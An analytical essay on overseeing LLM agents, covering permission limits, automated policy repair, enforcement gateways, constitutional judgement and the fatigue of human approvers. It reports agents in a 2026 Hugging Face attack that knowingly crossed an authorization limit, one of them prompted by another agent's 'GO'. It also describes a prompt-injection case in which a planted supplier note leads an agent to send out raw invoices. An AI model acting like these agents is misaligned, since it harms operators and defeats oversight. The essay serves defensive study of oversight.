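Many operators already accept a similar trade-off. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, in which 68 per cent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. An operator can slow some actions more than others. The retailer could let its agents answer questions at full speed but cap refunds above $500 at a few per agent per hour.

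Narrower permissions reduce the harm an agent can do per action, but they take a lot of work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes running the company's coding agent in a closed environment as safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability. Operators often avoid that work by having the agent ask permission whenever it reaches a limit, which can tire users into granting everything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling people's files. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval, in many cases to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session.

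Some harmful sequences also consist entirely of permitted steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A malicious note in a supplier's document leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send. The agent is allowed to send files and the auditor is an approved recipient, so removing any single permission that would prevent this would also prevent the task.

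### Software that repairs or enforces the rules

If people are the slow part, software could write the patch. Choi and colleagues' system, PolicyBank, keeps a separate entry for each thing an agent can do with a tool, such as cancelling an insured flight, and lists when that action is allowed. After each task, a second model reads the record of the agent's work and a developer's comments, then adds an entry, revises one or makes no change.

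The researchers tested it with simulated airline and shop customers whose cases exposed a gap between the written policy and the intended one. The table shows how often an agent running on Gemini 3 Pro got the airline's gap cases right.

| What the agent had to go on | Right on one attempt | Right on four attempts in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy only | 1% | 0% |
| PolicyBank, told only whether it passed or failed | 31% | 0% |
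| PolicyBank, with an explanation of what it should have done | 74% | 48% |
| Correction written by a person | 90% | 87% |

Performance on the airline's ordinary cases did not fall. With Claude Opus 4.5, the explained version raised the score on gap cases from 30 to 72 per cent. But there were only 21 of these airline cases, and each came directly after the failure that exposed its gap.

The explanation made most of the difference, and it came from a trusted developer who already knew what the company wanted. PolicyBank therefore automates drafting a patch, which was rarely the slow stage, but still needs a person to recognise that the agent's behaviour was wrong. It also makes bad patches. The airline's policy let insured customers cancel for "health or weather reasons", though the airline meant to cover other unforeseen events too. PolicyBank's first revision was too broad and allowed a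 cancellation by a customer who had changed plans. A later revision fixed this, but only after the mistake. Such mistakes are harmless in a test, but with live customers each one would cost the operator money.

*ESCROW* (Shu, Dan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at BMO Financial Group, a Canadian bank, that adds more checks to the same idea. The system maintains the instructions of an agent that audits mortgage documents. A language model proposes changes, but only a version that has passed tests can go live. Each category of case must keep at least a fixed share of its success rate from the start of the round of changes, so a gain on routine documents cannot hide a loss on unusual ones. The system also retests a sample of problems it solved earlier. Every change appears as a readable comparison of old and new text, which a compliance officer can approve.

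Automatic tests of this kind reduce *τ* in the review-time model. If they cut *τ* from 12 hours to one, the best review time at $6,000 an hour falls from 12 hours to 3.5. At $60,000 an hour, the best time rises from zero to about 70 minutes, because review is now fast enough to justify the delay. Faster testing is therefore more valuable than permission to skip testing, provided the tests cover the cases that matter.

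Other proposals concentrate on enforcement. In *Governing at Machine Speed*, Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi (2026) point to an attack in which intruders moved from one machine to another in 27 seconds. They argue that a person could not have read an alert and withdrawn access in that time. They propose a gateway that would permit, change, block or escalate each of an agent's actions within a tenth of a second, but acknowledge that nobody has built a prototype and that they have no performance data. Hossain and colleagues built and tested a smaller system, a monitor that traces where each file came from. Using it to block actions cut the share of attacks that succeeded against one agent from 43 per cent to 5 per cent.

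Fast enforcement puts a decision into effect almost immediately, even when the decision is wrong. Choi and colleagues observe that enforcement systems are designed as if the policy were complete and correct, and will enforce a faulty one as written. A gateway running the retailer's original instruction would have approved every $906 refund, each in well under a tenth of a second. In Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi's design, people still define the rules, thresholds and exceptions, so the patch delay for a faulty rule would remain.

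### Principles that leave room for judgement

An agent that understood why the retailer gives refunds would probably have paid $6 for the cable without any patch. Anthropic relies heavily on this idea. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), which describes how the company wants its general-access models to behave, compares two ways of guiding them. Clear rules are predictable, make violations easy to spot, and are harder for a manipulative user to argue away. But the people who write rules can't foresee every situation, and following a rule rigidly where it doesn't serve its purpose can lead to bad results.

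Anthropic generally prefers judgement to rules, and explains the reasons for most of its rules. It keeps firm rules for cases where errors would be very harmful, a model's judgement may not be reliable enough, or flexibility would encourage people to manipulate the model. It also worries about what a model learns from a narrow rule. For example, a model trained always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when that doesn't help the person, might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the people it talks to.

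Only good judgement by the agent can reduce the patch delay to zero for a gap that nobody foresaw. If that judgement is bad, the fault lies in the model's training, which is the slowest layer to change, and it may appear in many situations at once. Such a fault is also harder to find than a wrong line in a prompt.

An agent may also recognise a problem and not act on it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes the reasoning of an agent involved in the July attack. The agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and then returned to the goal of finding a solution. Another agent paused over whether to run code on Hugging Face's systems, until a third posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. These agents ran with reduced safeguards and were not Anthropic's models, so they are weak evidence about the constitution, but they do show that an agent can identify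 the limit it is about to cross.

Askell and colleagues allow for bad judgement by asking Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight, even when it is confident that it is right. They reason that training is imperfect and people need to be able to correct its mistakes. An operator could go further and let the agent use its judgement only to spot rules that seem to produce absurd results. The agent would then send the case to a person instead of following the rule or replacing it. The retailer might then have learned of the gap in its rules from the first broken cable, two days before the accounts department noticed. This works only if the person who receives the case has time to think about it.

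### What hurried approval still adds

At 33 seconds per action, reviewing the retailer's 60,000 actions an hour would take about 550 people working without a break. If the agents sent only one action in a hundred for approval, six people could manage.

Reviewers who have less time than they need tend to approve more. *Flow-by-Flow* cites evidence on patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), users of AI tools also said that they put finishing the task ahead of understanding the output when they were short of time.

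Hossain and colleagues directly measured how well people judge an agent's requests. They asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. The volunteers were split into four equal groups, and each group received a different amount of information.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
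| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Reviewers who saw only a bare description let through more than half of the unsafe requests. Those with the fullest display let through about a quarter and took only 17 seconds longer. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance, and even the best display did not help reviewers catch violations that depended on several linked steps. Real reviewers may well do worse than these volunteers, because they see far fewer unsafe requests and have less reason to be suspicious.

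A clearer display can also mislead people. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports that a new interface helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. People may also defer to a machine. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* reports an experiment with more than 1,300 teachers, who were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade if they believed an AI system had given it.

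Human reviewers also get worse with repetition. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users of the company's coding agent approve 97 per cent of its permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. A test with dangerous commands provides better evidence. The developer site Hyrax reports that human testers stopped 143 of 1,053, or 13.6 per cent, while Anthropic's classifier stopped 89 per cent. The testers blocked about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, since it was justifying a product that asks people less often, but the gap is too large to dismiss for that reason.

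Hyrax also reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposes before it starts work. Some of those rejections must be matters of taste, but people evidently read and consider plans, whereas they approve individual commands with little thought.

Evidence from software companies is more mixed. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a company told its developers to double their output with AI. The share of code changes reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the remaining reviews became less detailed. Yet the number of changes later reversed grew more slowly than the total. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found the opposite trend in review, with the share of agent-written changes that went through without it falling from over half to about 12 per cent by February 2026, close to the rate for human-written ones. Review doesn't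 have to collapse as volume grows, though counting reviews doesn't measure how carefully anyone read the changes.

Handing the checks to another model avoids fatigue, but the model still has to put effort into checking. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) planted wrong figures in drafts and had Claude Sonnet 5.5 review them. When the model looked up a single figure, it caught about a third of the errors. In one experiment, it corrected the error every time it looked up a line that exposed the error.

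Reid and colleagues suggest that operators test their reviewers by slipping known errors into the approval queue and measuring how many the reviewers catch under a normal workload. If they miss too many, the operator could send them fewer and larger decisions.

A change to a rule is that kind of decision, since one approval settles thousands of later actions. It also needs knowledge that the software may lack, because often only the people responsible for the policy know what it is meant to be. An approver who performs only as well as the volunteers with the barest display would let through 55 per cent of bad patches. In the review-time model, even that level of review cuts the chance of a bad patch from 20 to 11 per cent and saves an expected $90,000. With the best display, the expected saving is about $152,000.

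At $5,400 an hour, the first saving justifies a delay of about 17 hours and the second about 28. The retailer's draft waited 30 hours for the head of finance, and nearly all of that time passed before she opened the document. The delay cost $162,000, more than even the better review would have saved.
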